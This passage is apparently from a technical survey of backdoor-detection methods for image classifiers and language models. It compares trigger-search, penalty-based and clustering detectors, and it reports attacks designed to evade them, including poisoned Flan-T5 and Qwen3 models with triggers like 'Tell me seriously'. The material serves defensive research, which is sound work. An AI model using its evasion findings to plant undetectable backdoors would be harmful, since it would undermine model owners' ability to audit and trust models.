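A backdoor can also work without changing the head. The infected label's region in feature space then stays the same, and the backbone moves triggered images into it. HTell misses most such models, even though they have a poisoned part in image space.

No single label stands out when an attack infects every label, and the same may be true of clean-label attacks. For both, Yu, Yin and colleagues instead compare the model's scores with the average scores of known clean models. This variant can classify the model as poisoned but does not identify an infected label.

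### Access and cost

The table compares what the four main detectors require and how long they take on a CIFAR-10 model. *Model X-ray* reports the times for the first three, all measured on the same graphics card. The time for HTell comes from Yu, Yin and colleagues, who used a different card.

| Detector | Access to suspect model | Clean images | Models of known status | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-100 |
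|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | weights | 2,500 | none | 243 s | 2,432 s |
| MM-BD | weights | none | none | 75 s | 830 s |
| Model X-ray | output labels | 60 | a small set | 37 s | 36 s |
| HTell | inputs and outputs of the head | none | 570 in total | 0.009 s | not given |

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD run a separate search for every label, so both took about ten times as long with 100 labels as with 10. Model X-ray took the same time with 100 labels as with 10, because it always labels 200,000 points. Running time also depends on the network. Yu, Yin and colleagues report that, for a vision transformer with 200 labels, Neural Cleanse took more than a day and MM-BD at least an hour and a half.

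Wang and colleagues sped up Neural Cleanse, which could take 17 days to fully analyze their largest face models. The search finds an approximate trigger in its first few steps, and the remaining steps only refine it. So they stop it early and finish it only for the 100 labels with the smallest triggers, using another 100 random labels to estimate the normal spread of trigger sizes. For the face classifier with 1,283 labels, this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and barely changed the infected label's anomaly index.

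Model X-ray is the only one of the four that can inspect a model through a service that returns only labels. But a service that accepts only ordinary image files would cut off the extreme pixel values in the extended planes, and 200,000 queries could be expensive. HTell does not read the head's weights, but it must send numbers directly to the head, so in practice the defender needs the model itself. MM-BD needs inputs that can change gradually. Text consists of separate words, so Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest replacing the gradient search with one that tries discrete changes, such as a genetic algorithm.

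HTell's short running time does not include its preparation. Yu, Yin and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the type of noise, the score and the threshold for each architecture. With these settings, they could inspect thousands of models with almost no further computation, which suits a large public repository. A defender checking one model with an unfamiliar architecture would first have to train a collection of others. Even one clean model trained for the same task would provide the reference that these detectors are meant to do without.

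## Can a label's normal features be blocked so that only the trigger's effect remains?

MM-BD looks for the label that an input can reach with the largest margin, so it can fail when a clean label is unusually easy to recognise. For example, a traffic-sign classifier may respond more strongly to a stop sign's red octagon than to any trigger sticker. The clean "stop" label then has the largest margin, and the detector either flags it as infected or finds no outlier.

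Yang and colleagues observe that an infected label's score comes from both the trigger and the label's intrinsic features, which the network uses to recognise genuine members of the class. A clean label's score comes from intrinsic features alone. Their method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), searches for inputs that score highly while penalising those that contain the label's intrinsic features. Clean labels should then lose most of their score, while the infected label keeps the part that comes from the trigger.

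Like CSO, PoisHygiene (Guo and colleagues) looks for an input that receives a label without resembling the label's genuine members. PoisHygiene measures the resemblance with a separate clean model, whereas CSO uses the suspect model's own internal features and about ten clean images of each class. For CIFAR-10 that is 100 images, compared with the 20,000 labelled photographs PoisHygiene needs to train its reference model. CSO also avoids the false alarms that arise when two clean networks disagree.

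The drawback is that ten images have to represent a whole class. If none of them shows a frog from above, the search may still arrive at such a frog through features that the penalty doesn't cover. CSO is also an addition to detectors that look for an outlier among the labels, so, unlike PoisHygiene, it has to assume that most labels are clean.

### A calculation with three features

Yang and colleagues explain the idea with a linear classifier, in which the logit of label *k* is w_k · y, a weighted sum of the input's features. Suppose there are three features. Genuine members of a clean label have only the first, genuine members of the infected label have only the second, and the third is the trigger. The search considers only inputs of length 1, because otherwise doubling an input would double its logit. The largest logit is then the length of the label's weight vector.

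| Label | Weights | Largest logit | Feature to block | Largest logit after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | first | 0 |
| Infected | (0, 3, 2) | √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 | second | 2 |

Before blocking, the clean label has the larger logit, so a detector would flag the wrong label. CSO then allows only inputs at right angles to the genuine members of the label under inspection. This constraint sets the first feature to 0 for the clean label, and nothing else contributes to that label's logit. For the infected label, it sets the second feature to 0, but the input (0, 0, 1) still produces a logit of 2 through the trigger.

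A clean label's weights are a sum of its own training examples, each multiplied by a nonnegative number, so an input at right angles to all those examples has a logit of 0 for that label. The infected label's weights also include a multiple of an example *b* that carries the trigger. Blocking the genuine examples leaves the part of *b* that is at right angles to them.

This argument depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real classifiers. Yang and colleagues say that the weights have this form in multi-class versions of the support vector machine and the perceptron, two older kinds of linear classifier. But the usual versions of both also subtract examples of other classes. If that changed the clean label's weights to (5, −1, 0), the label would still have a logit of 1 after blocking.

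The triggered example must also lie outside the span of the genuine ones, which means that scaling and adding genuine examples can't reproduce it. This is doubtful for raw pixels, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and each class has 5,000 training images, enough to reproduce almost any image this way. Blocking everything they span would leave no input to search. Finally, *b* is a whole picture, such as a stop sign with a sticker, so what remains after blocking may include parts of the stop sign. Experiments are needed to test whether blocking helps in the way the derivation suggests it could.

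### From exact blocking to a penalty

For a deep network, Yang and colleagues replace the exact rule with a penalty on the features that the last convolutional layer produces. They first learn which of these features matter for each class. Let S_a(x) be the features of image *x*, and let S_b be the rest of the network, which turns features into logits. The mask v_k contains a number from 0 to 1 for each feature. The method chooses the mask that makes the following difference as small as possible over the clean images of class *k*:

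L(S_b(v_k · S_a(x)), k) − L(S_b((1 − v_k) · S_a(x)), k)

The first loss is small if the network still recognises the class from the features that the mask keeps. The second is large if the network cannot recognise the class from what the mask leaves out. The mask should therefore keep the intrinsic features and drop the rest.

The penalty compares a candidate input with the masked features of each clean image. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Negative values count as 0, and the penalty C is the average over the clean images. With MM-BD, the search then minimises

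−margin + λC

where λ is 400. This number is large because Yang and colleagues chose it to balance the two terms.

Suppose a genuine speed-limit sign has the masked features (4, 3, 0), and the search could choose among three inputs. The numbers are invented.

| Features of the input | Cosine similarity | C | Margin | −margin + 400C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 0) | 1 | 1 | 300 | 100 |
| (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 200 | −56 |
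| (−4, 0, 3) | −0.64 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Plain MM-BD would select the input with a margin of 300, which is a typical speed-limit sign. With the penalty, the search selects the one with a margin of 200, which relies mainly on another feature. If negative similarities counted, the last input would score −276 and be selected despite its tiny margin, just because it is unlike a speed-limit sign. After the search, the detector compares the labels by their margins, without the penalty.

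The same penalty can be added to Neural Cleanse, so that its search for a small patch also penalises patches that give images intrinsic features of the label. For a clean "airplane" label, this penalises a small patch that looks like an airplane, so the patch found should be larger. Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the logit, as in the derivation, but detected more attacks by maximising the margin.

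### Whether triggers avoid the intrinsic features

CSO can isolate the trigger's effect only if the trigger does not rely on the label's intrinsic features. Yang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by comparing images with genuine members of the infected class, using the same masks and cosine similarity. The table shows results for five of their eight attacks.

| Attack | Other classes, no trigger | Other classes, with trigger | Genuine members |
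|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Faint blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Reduced colour depth (Bpp) | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

In six of the eight attacks, adding the trigger slightly lowered the similarity to the infected class, which supports the method. In the other two, the trigger more than doubled the similarity. Those two triggers work partly by producing the infected class's features in the network, so penalizing those features will also suppress some of the trigger's effect. One of the two, Bpp, was also the all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10 that MM-BD with CSO missed most often.

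### How much the settings matter

Yang and colleagues tested different settings against one-to-one BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10, including the harder version in which the attacker adds correctly labelled images with the trigger to limit collateral damage. They ran the detector five times on each of ten models. The figures are the percentages of runs in which the detector cleared a clean model, or flagged a poisoned one and named the right label. Unless a row lists a different setting, the penalty weight is 400, the features come from the last convolutional layer, and there are ten clean images per class.

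| Setting | Clean | BadNets | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MM-BD, no penalty | 86 | 66 | 40 |
| CSO with the usual settings | 96 | 96 | 70 |
| Penalty weight 100 | 84 | 70 | 44 |
| Penalty weight 200 | 90 | 90 | 66 |
| Penalty weight 800 | 90 | 96 | 68 |
| Features from the 9th layer | 88 | 74 | 56 |
| Features from the 13th layer | 96 | 88 | 64 |
| One mask shared by all classes | 98 | 88 | 36 |
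| Negative similarities counted | 96 | 70 | 32 |
| 1 clean image per class | 70 | 84 | 44 |
| 5 clean images per class | 92 | 96 | 68 |
| 100 clean images per class | 100 | 96 | 72 |

A weight of 100 is too small to make much difference, but from 200 upwards the exact value matters little. Later layers work better than earlier ones. Small differences in the table are not meaningful, because a single run accounts for two percentage points and each figure comes from only ten models.

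With one clean image per class, the detector raised a false alarm in 30% of runs on clean models, more than with no penalty. One image evidently captures too few of a class's intrinsic features, while five capture nearly enough, at least for CIFAR-10. The method also tolerates some errors in the clean set. When Yang and colleagues mislabelled 30% of these images, detection fell only from 96% to 90% for BadNets and from 70% to 66% for the harder version. Blurring the images or changing their colours had almost no effect, though a defender's own photographs could differ from the training data in other ways too.

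### Blocking every class at once

A penalty on intrinsic features does not require a trigger, so it can also help find poisoning that doesn't use one. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) studied attacks that, like those in the PoisHygiene tests, give an existing label to pictures from outside the classifier's task. In this study, the pictures all came from one hidden class, such as frogs labelled "ship" in a classifier with no "frog" label.

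They made 90 such classifiers from CIFAR-10, one for each ordered pair of classes. The classifiers gave the infected label to 93.4% of new pictures from the hidden class. Their accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean classifiers. On a ten-class subset of TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time.

To detect the attack, the search looks for an image that the model confidently assigns to any label but whose features resemble none of the known classes. It minimises

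C(z) + βH(z)

Here C is the average similarity to the known classes, again with negative values counted as 0. H is the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain of one label. The search starts from 64 random images, discards those that end with low confidence, and keeps the one with the smallest C. If that C is below a threshold, the detector flags the label the model gives the image.

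With 30 clean images per class, this gave an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet. MM-BD reached only 0.58 and 0.60, and Neural Cleanse 0.60 and 0.36. Their low scores are expected, because the hidden class has no repeated pattern for either method to find. All these estimates are rough because each collection had only ten clean models.

The poisoned CIFAR-10 models learned from all 5,000 pictures of the hidden class, a tenth of the training set, so the search had a lot to find, as in the PoisHygiene tests. The search seemed to find what the attacker had added. When Yang and colleagues restricted it to smoother images, it often produced cross shapes like a body and wings for models with hidden airplanes, and it produced shapes like antlers or sails for other models.

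### Ordinary words that hide a trigger

The problem of intrinsic features is worse in text. If an attacker has infected the label "positive" in a classifier of film reviews, a detector can add candidate tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads) to negative reviews and check which ones change the label to positive. But "magnificent" may change the label even in a clean model, and an attacker has little reason to choose it as a trigger because praise in a hostile review is easy to notice.

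Li and colleagues showed this problem in the small language model they had poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously." They ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each one moved negative reviews towards "positive". Their measure, M, is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the label under inspection, so a lower M means a stronger effect. Words such as "Effective" and "adept" ranked at the top, while "seriously" ranked 830th. The word "bland" had a lower M for the clean label "negative" than any word did for "positive", so a detector that compared each label's strongest word would have named the wrong label.

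Longer phrases did not help. The best three-token phrase for "positive" had an M of −0.9990 in the poisoned model and −0.9967 in a clean one, and the real trigger ranked 1,892nd.

A defender could try to exclude sentiment words with a blacklist. However, the poisoned model gave the trigger word "seriously" alone a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive, so a strict blacklist based on that model's output would exclude the trigger too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of this work, combined a cosine penalty with a milder blacklist taken from the model before fine-tuning. "Seriously" then ranked among the top five tokens in all five poisoned models tested. But the length of the blacklist depended heavily on the cut-off, rising from 1,789 to 10,148 positive tokens when the cut-off fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

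*CSO-LLM* drops the blacklist and relies on a revised penalty. Let φ(x) be the model's internal features for a negative review *x*, φ(x + z) the features after adding a phrase *z*, and φ(x′) the features of a genuine positive review. The penalty C is the average cosine similarity between

φ(x + z) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x).

The first difference is the change the phrase causes, and the second is the direction from the negative review towards a positive one. A word of praise moves the features in that direction, while a neutral trigger should change the label without moving them that way. The search minimises M + λC. The table shows the results for three words with λ = 50.

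| Word | M | C | M + 50C | Rank by M | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 19.9 | 6 | 6,854 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

Some of the other published ranks don't match the published values. For example, "Infectious" ranks above "MUST" although its sum is higher. These discrepancies are small compared with the fall of the sentiment words and the rise of "seriously".

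The penalty dominates this ranking. M ranges only from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.04 in C outweighs the largest possible difference in M. A word can therefore rank well without changing the label, so the detector makes its final decision from M alone, after the search has chosen the phrases.

### Searching for phrases

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token phrases, so Li and colleagues build phrases one token at a time. They rank all single tokens, keep the best 20, try adding every token to each of these in every order, and again keep the best 20. They stop when another token improves the result by less than 5%. Moving "seriously" to second place makes this search practical, because a trigger word ranked 830th would be dropped in the first step.

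A faster version of the search doesn't try real words. It follows the gradient to directly adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this took 20 minutes, while the search over words took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours). But the resulting embeddings may not correspond to any actual phrase, so this version can flag a label without revealing the trigger.

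For a task with at least five labels, both versions use a p-value like MM-BD's. With fewer labels, they flag the model if −M exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.9.

The defender must also choose λ and the layer that supplies the features. Li and colleagues do this without any models known to be clean. They make 20 copies of the suspect model, fine-tune ten on clean examples, and plant a known backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in the other ten. They choose the layer where this trigger moves the features least towards the infected class, and then the λ that best separates the two groups. If the suspect is already poisoned, however, the "clean" copies may keep the original backdoor, and a λ that correctly exposed it would then appear to cause false alarms.

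### Results on language models

Li and colleagues tested four models on two tasks, sorting film reviews into positive and negative and sorting questions into seven topics. Their triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb", each with clean-label and dirty-label poisoning. The table totals their results across triggers and poisoning rates. A detection counts only if the detector identifies the right label.

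| Model | Task | Poisoned models caught: words | Embeddings | No penalty | Clean models flagged, of 10: words | Embeddings | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | reviews | 77 of 80 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Flan-T5-small | topics | 38 of 40 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Flan-T5-large | reviews | 70 of 80 | 65 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Flan-T5-large | topics | 37 of 40 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
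| Qwen3-0.6B | reviews | 75 of 80 | 71 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | topics | 76 of 80 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | reviews | 37 of 40 | 32 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | topics | 38 of 40 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Overall, the search over words caught 93% of the poisoned models and flagged 6% of the clean ones. The search over embeddings caught 86% and flagged 12.5%. PICCOLO, an earlier detector for text and the closest competitor, caught 70% of the poisoned review classifiers but only 22% of the topic classifiers.

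The search without the penalty flagged 95% of the clean models, which confirms that sentiment and topic words cause false alarms. Its scores of zero on poisoned review classifiers are harder to explain. With only two labels, a detector that flagged every model and guessed the label would be right about half the time. The search must have consistently favoured the wrong label, although the best three-token phrases in Li and colleagues' example favoured the right one.

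Detection also depends on the form of the penalty. Li and colleagues tried one closer to the version for images, which compares the change a phrase causes with the features of positive reviews rather than with the direction towards them. With this penalty, the method caught 23 of 40 poisoned models instead of 38 on the topic task with Qwen3-4B, and flagged five clean models instead of one.

The search over words also recovered 92% of the tokens in "Tell me seriously" across all the poisoned models. A model's owner can use a recovered trigger to filter inputs or retrain the model. The comparison with the search without the penalty is less reliable for token recovery, because that search's figures are identical for three combinations of model and task, and identical again for two others. Some were probably copied by mistake.

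The same penalty can help when a model writes free text and has no label to infect. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned models so that a trigger made their summaries up to seven times longer, which costs the user more. Words such as "Expanded" also lengthen summaries in clean models, so a search for length alone flagged seven to ten of every ten clean models. With a penalty on changes that resemble an explicit request for a long summary, the search flagged at most three in ten clean models and still caught at least eight in ten poisoned ones.

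## What changes when the defender has the training data?

A defender with the training set already has the attacker's poisoned examples, so they don't have to construct inputs in the poisoned part of a decision region. They have to find the infected label, which is the one whose training examples are a mix of healthy and poisoned ones.

### Counting the labels

The simplest check needs no network at all. An attacker who gives many images the same wrong label makes that label more common. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, work out how much more common at a poisoning rate of 20%. With ten equal classes, the infected label holds all the poisoned images and a tenth of the clean ones:

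0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Every other label holds 8% of the data, so anyone who counts will find the infected one. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the sum is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109

and every other label holds 9.9%. The classes in CIFAR-10 are exactly equal in size, so even this surplus would show there, but few collections are so even. The digits in MNIST range from 9.0% to 11.2% of the training images without any attack. Counting works better with more classes. With 200 equal classes and 1% poisoning, the infected label holds 1.5% of the data and every other label 0.5%.

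Counting fails for clean-label poisoning if the attacker alters images that already have the chosen label, because no label then gains any examples.

Arazzi and Nocera argue that detectors with access to the training data cannot beat this count, and that their performance comes from the access rather than the algorithm. This is fair for tests at a 20% rate, where counting is already perfect, but it leaves open how useful the algorithms are at lower rates or when class sizes vary.

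### One group or two

In most of these algorithms, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it, and records the features from the last hidden layer. The defender then checks, for each label, whether the features of its examples form one group or two.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reduced each example's features to ten numbers and split them with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats. It always returns two clusters, even for a clean label, so the defender needs a further test. They tried three:

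- The size of the smaller cluster. A clean label should split roughly in half, while a poisoned one should split into a large healthy cluster and a small poisoned one.
- The silhouette score. For each example, let *a* be its average distance to its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other. The score is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b), and it is high when the clusters are compact and far apart.
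- Reclassification. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network without it, and has that network label the removed examples. The score is the number that get their original label divided by the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poisoning.

The table shows some of the results, with the value for the poisoned label first and the value for the same label without poison second.

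| Label | Smaller cluster | Silhouette | Reclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Reclassification separated every pair by a wide margin, but it requires training another network. The silhouette score could not distinguish the poisoned warning signs from the clean ones.

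Clustering put more than 99.9% of the digits on the correct side. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the high accuracy came from using the network's features. Counting the examples under each label would not have helped with the digits, because they were poisoned with Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack, which added examples to all ten labels.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters still separated poisoned images from healthy ones, rather than separating the individual digits. They attribute this to training, which requires a network to distinguish a 4 from the merged class but doesn't require it to distinguish a 7 from an 8.

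That explanation doesn't apply to clean-label poisoning, where the altered images do belong to the class they're labeled as. Reclassification should fail there too, since a network trained without those images would probably still give them their correct label.

### Testing for a mixture

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, replaced k-means with a statistical test called SCAn. They assume that an example's features are the sum of two parts,

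r = μ + ε

where μ is the same for every member of a class and ε is variation, such as lighting or pose, that follows the same distribution in every class. A small clean set shows how large this variation normally is. For each label, SCAn then compares two explanations of the features: one centre μ for all the examples, or two centres with the same variation around each. The score J is the total squared distance of the examples from the single centre minus their total squared distance from the nearer of the two, with distances measured in units of normal variation.

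Suppose there is one feature with a normal variance of 1. A clean label has examples at −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their squared distances from the single centre at 0 add up to 4, and the best pair of centres reduces this to 1, so J is 3. An infected label has healthy examples at −1, 0, 0 and 1 and two poisoned ones at 6. The single centre is at 2, and the squared distances from it add up to 50. Centres at 0 and 6 reduce this to 2, so J is 48.

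Two centres always fit at least as well as one, so SCAn compares the labels with one another, using the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does. J is a sum over examples, so a label with more examples tends to score higher for that reason alone.

On 1,376 traffic-sign models with ordinary backdoors, both SCAn and activation clustering could catch 99% of infected labels without flagging any clean ones. For one-to-one attacks in which the attacker also adds correctly labelled images with the trigger, activation clustering had to flag 90.6% of clean labels to catch 99% of infected ones, while SCAn had to flag only 0.15%.

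Tang and colleagues also tried SCAn on the trigger-free "poison frogs" attack, adding 70 altered dog photographs to the training set of a dog-and-fish classifier. J was far higher for "dog", the infected label, than for "fish". This is a single test with two labels, but it is direct evidence that the recipe does not depend on a trigger.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, start from the observation that two groups can overlap and still vary in different directions. PiDAn finds the main directions in which a label's examples vary. Healthy examples are usually the majority and vary more, so these directions should describe them best and leave more of the poisoned examples unexplained. The method then gives each example a weight by solving

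maximise aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa subject to aᵀa = 1.

The columns of X are the examples' features, the columns of P are the main directions, and *a* is the list of weights. Multiplying by I − PPᵀ removes the part of the features that lies along the main directions, so examples with a large shared remainder get large weights. PiDAn flags a label if two bell curves fit the weights of its examples much better than one.

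Wang, Li and colleagues compared all three methods on traffic signs and on 20 classes from ImageNet. The table gives the share of infected labels caught and the share of clean labels flagged. The hidden-trigger attack uses poisoned images that look like genuine members of the infected class.

| Method | ImageNet, hidden trigger: caught | Flagged | Traffic signs, BadNets: caught | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
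| Activation clustering, silhouette above 0.10 | 50% | 39.5% | 100% | 59.5% |
| Activation clustering, silhouette above 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 18.8% |
| SCAn | 83% | 6.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| PiDAn | 88% | 2.1% | 100% | 4.0% |

Across all six combinations of attack and collection, PiDAn caught about 96% of infected labels and flagged at most 5.5% of clean ones. For a classifier with 43 labels, 5.5% is about two clean labels flagged. Activation clustering did badly, but it was tested with the silhouette score instead of reclassification, the method its designers had found best.

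The ImageNet half of this test has the weakness that Arazzi and Nocera describe. Each class had 800 genuine images and the attack added 400 to the infected one, so counting the images in each class would have found every infected label without a false alarm. The traffic-sign classes naturally differ in size, which makes those results more informative, but the results come from only three pairs of source and infected labels.

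PiDAn also needs a fair amount of poisoned data to detect an attack. When there were only 5% as many poisoned images as genuine ones, its score for the infected label fell to about 2, below the threshold of 3. The attack was also weaker at that level, but it still succeeded 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on traffic signs.

### Clean-label poisoning

A class can have natural subgroups, so finding a second group is not enough to detect a clean-label attack. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) adds a test of how each group affects the classifier. Its method, CCA-UD, first looks for dense areas in the features, without fixing the number of clusters in advance, and the clusters can differ greatly in size.

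For each cluster, CCA-UD calculates

β = (average features of the cluster) − (average features of clean examples with the same label).

If the cluster contains speed-limit signs with a sticker, the subtraction removes most of what makes them speed-limit signs and leaves the effect of the sticker. CCA-UD adds β to the features of clean images from the other classes and counts how many the classifier now labels "speed limit". If most are, it treats the cluster as poisoned. For a natural subgroup, β should be small and change few labels. Iwahana and colleagues also look for a shift that sends other classes to the infected label, but they have to calculate one, while CCA-UD takes it from the training examples.

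CCA-UD found 96.6% of the poisoned images in a clean-label attack on digits and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean images in the infected class. In a similar attack on pictures of clothes, it found all the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the clean ones. These are percentages of images, so they don't measure how many clean labels the method would flag. The digit result comes from few models, because the clean-label backdoor worked in only three to five of every ten attempts.

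How well the older methods work depends heavily on what share of the infected class is poisoned. The table gives the AUROC for separating poisoned from healthy images in a dirty-label attack on digits.

| Share of the class poisoned | Activation clustering | SCAn | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

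K-means handles clusters of very unequal size badly, which explains the low score in the first row. In the last row, activation clustering and SCAn separate the images almost perfectly but identify the clean group as the poisoned one, because both methods treat the smaller group as poisoned.

### Do the groups have to separate?

All these methods assume that poisoned and healthy examples of a label differ in the network's features. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images per attack. The assumption held for six earlier attacks, and SPECTRE, a related method based on robust statistics, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images for each. Activation clustering removed all of them for BadNets but none for two of the other attacks, so a method can fail even when the poisoned and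 healthy examples are separate.

They then designed two attacks as counterexamples, in which the network has to combine the trigger with an image's ordinary features. The silhouette score fell to about 0.1, from at least 0.26 for the earlier attacks. None of the four detection methods they tried removed more than 13.3% of the poisoned images. Poisoning therefore commonly separates poisoned images from clean ones, but it does not have to.

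When Qi and colleagues fitted a boundary with full knowledge of which images were poisoned, they still found some difference between poisoned and clean images in the counterexamples, so a better method might detect it without that knowledge. The attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. One of them succeeded only 76.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the attack it was based on, but the other still succeeded 97.5% of the time, so hiding does not always make an attack much less successful.

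PiDAn also offers a partial reply. Under the hidden-trigger attack on traffic signs, even a linear boundary fitted with the true answers correctly classified only 68% to 77% of the images as poisoned or clean. PiDAn still identified about 90% of the poisoned images in a difficult case, where the source and infected labels were both speed limits. But the hidden-trigger attack was not one of those that Qi and colleagues designed.

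Poor separation can also occur when the attacker makes no attempt to hide. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. A defender can also mistake clean data for poisoned data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of purely clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included backdoor samples.

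These problems persist in recent work. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) tested networks that first learn features from unlabelled images. SCAn identified the poisoned class on CIFAR-10 but failed completely on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Activation clustering gave the attacked class a lower silhouette score than clean classes.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) combines clustering with a score for how far each example lies along its label's main direction of variation. It also limits the size of the smaller cluster, to 35% by default. This reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them, because two of the clean digit classes in the 2018 experiments split 30 to 70, and a 35% limit would not exclude their smaller clusters.

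*SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the same two techniques when many participants train a shared model, each on their own data. It treats an example as suspicious if either technique flags it. This should catch more poisoned examples, but it also includes the false alarms from both techniques.

### When the surplus is visible only in the model

Arazzi and Nocera's own detector, LoRAcle, does not use the training data. It needs the model's weights and a small clean set, and it tests how easily the model adapts to each label. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains a small addition, ΔW, on images of one label. ΔW is a low-rank adapter, the product of two narrow matrices, so it has few adjustable numbers. The detector then calculates

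E = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ and C = ⟨W, ΔW⟩ / (‖W‖ · ‖ΔW‖).

E is the relative size of the change and C is its alignment with the existing weights. Arazzi and Nocera expect an infected label to need only a small, well-aligned change, because the model has already learned a strong shortcut to it. They standardise both values across the labels and pick the label with the highest C minus E. The detector does this once with clean images and once with images it generates from the model.

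At a poisoning rate of 20%, LoRAcle ranked the infected label first in 86.7% of models, compared with 80.0% for MM-BD and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. The lead over MM-BD is only about one and a half standard errors, and MM-BD needs no clean images. But LoRAcle was more consistent, ranking the infected label first in at least 67% of models for every combination of network and image collection, while MM-BD ranged from 0% to 100%.

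The imbalance that makes counting so easy at this rate may also help LoRAcle. A model that saw one label more than three times as often as any other might adapt to it differently even without a trigger. The TinyImageNet results are consistent with this concern. With 200 classes and 10% poisoning, the infected label had about 21 times its normal share, and the usual rule ranked it 180th in one network and 132nd in another. Arazzi and Nocera attribute this to the label's extra examples, which made the change larger instead of smaller. A revised rule that flags any unusual size ranked the label first and second, but reduced accuracy on the smaller collections from 86.7% to 78.3%. Testing clean models with one overrepresented class would show how much of the signal comes from label frequency.

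At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, LoRAcle was not much better than chance. It flagged about three of the ten labels on average, and the infected label was among them in 42% of models. Picking three labels at random would include it about 30% of the time.

Every detector in the comparison failed on most or all of the models poisoned with Narcissus, a clean-label attack that adds a faint pattern to whole images of the infected class. LoRAcle and MM-BD each ranked the infected label first in one of four CIFAR-10 models. K-Arm, another trigger-search method, did so in none of four, and Neural Cleanse in neither of the two it was tested on.

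LoRAcle flags a model when its two tests pick the same label. This happened in 25% of 48 clean models, and in 41.7% of those with ten labels. Two independent random picks from ten labels would agree only 10% of the time, so the tests evidently tend to favour the same clean labels. Acting on these false alarms did fairly little harm. When the system retrained the wrongly flagged models to remove the supposed backdoor, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average and never by more than 4.7.

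## Which attacks are caught, which are missed, and how often are clean labels flagged?

Most defenders have only the finished model. With only the model to inspect, a detector's performance depends heavily on the attack. Published detection rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same detector.

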